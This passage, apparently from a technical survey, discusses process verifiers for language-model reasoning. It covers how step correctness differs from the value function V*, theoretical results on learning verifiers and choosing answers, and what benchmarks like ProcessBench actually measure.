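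The correctness of a step is a different quantity from V*. A correct first step in a hard proof may leave the base model with a 1 per cent chance of finishing it, while a wrong step may leave a high chance of success if the model usually corrects the mistake. A verifier trained to identify correct steps can therefore do so very accurately and still give a sampler the wrong ratios, however much data it is trained on.

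### What theory says about learning

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies the case where β log V*(s) is a weighted sum of known features of s. According to Rohatgi and colleagues' summary, the paper's algorithm explores deliberately and learns an accurate value function in time that depends on step-level rather than whole-answer coverage. Learning a verifier can therefore preserve the computational advantage of using one, but the analysis applies only to this linear case.

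*Q♯* (2025) trains value functions with distributional reinforcement learning, which models the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its average. The method provably converges to the optimal policy under assumptions that the paper calls mild. It was more accurate than earlier value-based methods on mathematics problems and stayed closer to the base model in KL divergence.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether rewards for single steps are worth collecting. They assume that an answer's total reward is the sum of its step rewards, and that the data records only the total. A learner picks the step-reward function whose sums best fit the recorded totals. For any policy, the error in its estimated average reward is then at most of order

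H^(3/2) · √(C_sa · log(M/δ)/n),

where n is the number of answers, M is the number of candidate reward functions and 1−δ is the confidence. C_sa is the largest ratio between how often the policy and the data reach the same state and take the same action. Up to factors polynomial in H, the learner needs no more data than if it saw every step's reward.

The result is useful when many histories lead to the same state, as in a board game. In token-by-token text, a state includes everything written so far, so C_sa is essentially the whole-answer coverage, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. This coverage is about 4 × 10^17 for the target in the hundred-letter problem. The theorem therefore doesn't show that final rewards are enough to train a verifier for long texts.

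Jia and colleagues also show how to turn values into step rewards for reinforcement learning. The advantage of a step is V*(sz) − V*(s), the change in value it causes when the base model completes the text. These changes add up to τ(y) − Z over a full answer, so maximising their sum maximises the final reward. Using the values themselves as step rewards can favour the wrong answer. Suppose one answer has values of 0.9 after each of its four steps and another has 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The values add up to 3.6 and 2.5, but the second answer has the higher final reward.

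Rohatgi and colleagues also cite Balcan, Blum, Li and Sharma (2025), who study how many examples it takes to learn a verifier for whole chains of reasoning.

### Learning to choose without learning the reward

A user who needs only one good answer may not need accurate scores. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) consider a learner that sees prompts, k base-model answers to each, and a label of good or bad for every answer. They assume that the true reward function belongs to a known class and that the base model gives a good answer to any prompt with probability at least γ. Given k fresh answers to a new prompt, the learner has to pick a good one with probability at least 1−ε.

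They prove that this is possible exactly when what they call the alignment dimension is finite. It is the size d of the largest set of answer pairs, each with a prompt, where for any choice of one winner per pair, some reward function in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. If d is unlimited, labels on some pairs may give no information about the others.

Their method learns to predict the better answer in pairs where exactly one is good. It then compares all k candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If these predictions are right, every good answer beats all the bad ones, while a bad answer can beat at most the other bad ones, so a good answer wins. The method needs k of about (1/γ) · log(2/ε) candidates and

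k² · (d + log(1/δ))/ε

training prompts, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.2, ε = 0.1, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this means 15 candidates and about 29,000 prompts.

One of their examples shows why choosing can be easier than scoring. Each prompt has two possible answers. The first is always good, and the second may be good or bad, with no pattern across prompts. A learner therefore can't infer the reward of the second answer to a new prompt from any finite training set. If its learned reward function wrongly accepts a bad second answer, best-of-N may return that answer. But the learner can choose the first answer whenever it is among the candidates. If only the second answer is there, it must be good, as long as at least one candidate is good.

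In another example, every yes-or-no reward function learned in advance fails on new prompts, but comparing the candidates with each other succeeds. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a numerical score could work there. In a third example, the pessimistic rule fails. It accepts an answer only if every reward function consistent with the data accepts it, and there may be no such answer.

These results don't provide a process verifier for the samplers in the earlier sections. Those samplers require an estimate of how much better one answer is than another, as a factor, and a comparison only shows which is better. The guarantee also requires k to grow as 1/γ, as it does for whole-answer rejection, so the method is no more efficient when success is rare.

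### What the benchmarks measure

Most published error rates for process verifiers measure how well they find mistakes. The best-known benchmark, ProcessBench, contains solutions by various language models to problems from four mathematics datasets. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or labelled the solution as fully correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes the F1 score as the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier finds the first error, and the share of correct solutions it accepts. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0 because it finds no errors.

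*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares training labels on this benchmark. PAV labels score a step by the progress it makes, much like the advantage.

| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 35.2 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 27.7 |
| PAV | 51.8 | 43.8 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 36.6 |

The paper's own labels, which reward steps that move the model towards the known answer, did better than Monte Carlo labels on all four datasets. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise reports a very low F1 for a verifier trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale training on step labels, had the best overall result in the 2026 paper's comparison.

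A verifier with a low F1 may still estimate V* well. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* treats the first step with a score below 0.5 as the error. Suppose the base model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time and a correct first step raises this to 25 per cent. An exact V* would score that step 0.25, so the step would be wrongly marked as an error. A verifier that gives 1 until the first error and 0 afterwards would get a perfect F1, but its score after the correct first step would be four times too high. If the base model sometimes recovers from errors, the scores of 0 would also violate every uniform error bound.

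Other evaluations choose the rule to suit the verifier. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes rules that judge a step by the change in score, and picks the rule and threshold that work best for each model on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. This is fairer to value functions, but the result no longer shows whether the scores are on the right scale.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a verifier that also predicts how reliable its score is. The method lowers each score by half the predicted standard deviation, so a score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2 becomes 0.7. This adjustment may help to select answers, but if the original scores were correct on average, it makes them too low for a sampler. The evaluation uses VisualProcessBench, where verifiers classify steps as correct or wrong, with a threshold tuned for each model.

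*GPRM* (2026) describes several newer tests. PRMBench requires a verifier to find every faulty step, not just the first. Agent Error Bench requires it to find the earliest critical error in records of AI agents' work, including shopping and household tasks. Preference Proxy Evaluations tests which of two finished answers a model prefers. *SCAN* (2025), which removes noise from Monte Carlo labels, also reports best-of-8 accuracy, scoring each answer by its lowest-rated step.

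The theory has no exact counterpart for any of these tests, but some come close.

| Test | Nearest error measure in the theory |
|---|---|
| ProcessBench, correct solutions | Tail probability of severe underestimates, combined over all lengths |
| ProcessBench, faulty solutions | Overestimates after a mistake, without their size |
| PRMBench, VisualProcessBench | Errors in both directions, counted by step and without their size |
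| Agent Error Bench | Overestimates after a mistake in an agent's record |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | Pairwise error on finished answers |
| Best-of-8 accuracy | Pairwise error, mainly among the highest scores |

The verifier's accuracy on correct solutions is the most informative ProcessBench figure. With 0-or-1 rewards, the target consists of the base model's correct answers. If the verifier scores a step near 0 in 10 per cent of them, particle filtering may lose up to about 10 per cent of the target. However, the solutions in ProcessBench come from many models, so the figure may not apply to the base model in use.

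Finding errors seems related to judging whole answers. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, found that models with higher step accuracy also judged final outcomes more accurately. Choosing answers first by predicted outcome and then by step scores improved best-of-N results for every model used to generate them.

### Checking the average-case condition directly

When rewards are 0 or 1 and the base model succeeds reasonably often, a developer can estimate both averages in the average-case condition. The overestimation average at a given length is the mean score over the base model's drafts divided by its success rate. For the underestimation average, the developer cuts correct answers at that length, lets the base model complete each one afresh, and averages

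(reward of the new completion)/(score of the partial answer).

The expected reward of the new completion is V*(s), so the result is an unbiased estimate of the average of V*/V̂ under the target, even with only one completion per partial answer. At a success rate of 10 per cent, collecting 1,000 correct answers takes about 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 correct answers and a nearly exact verifier, the estimate has a standard error of at most about 0.1. None of the benchmarks above includes either average.

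The check can miss rare errors, such as a string of fifty a's that scores far too low, and it does not establish whether a uniform bound holds. At a success rate of one in a million, the same precision could require 100 million correct answers, each taking about a million attempts to find.
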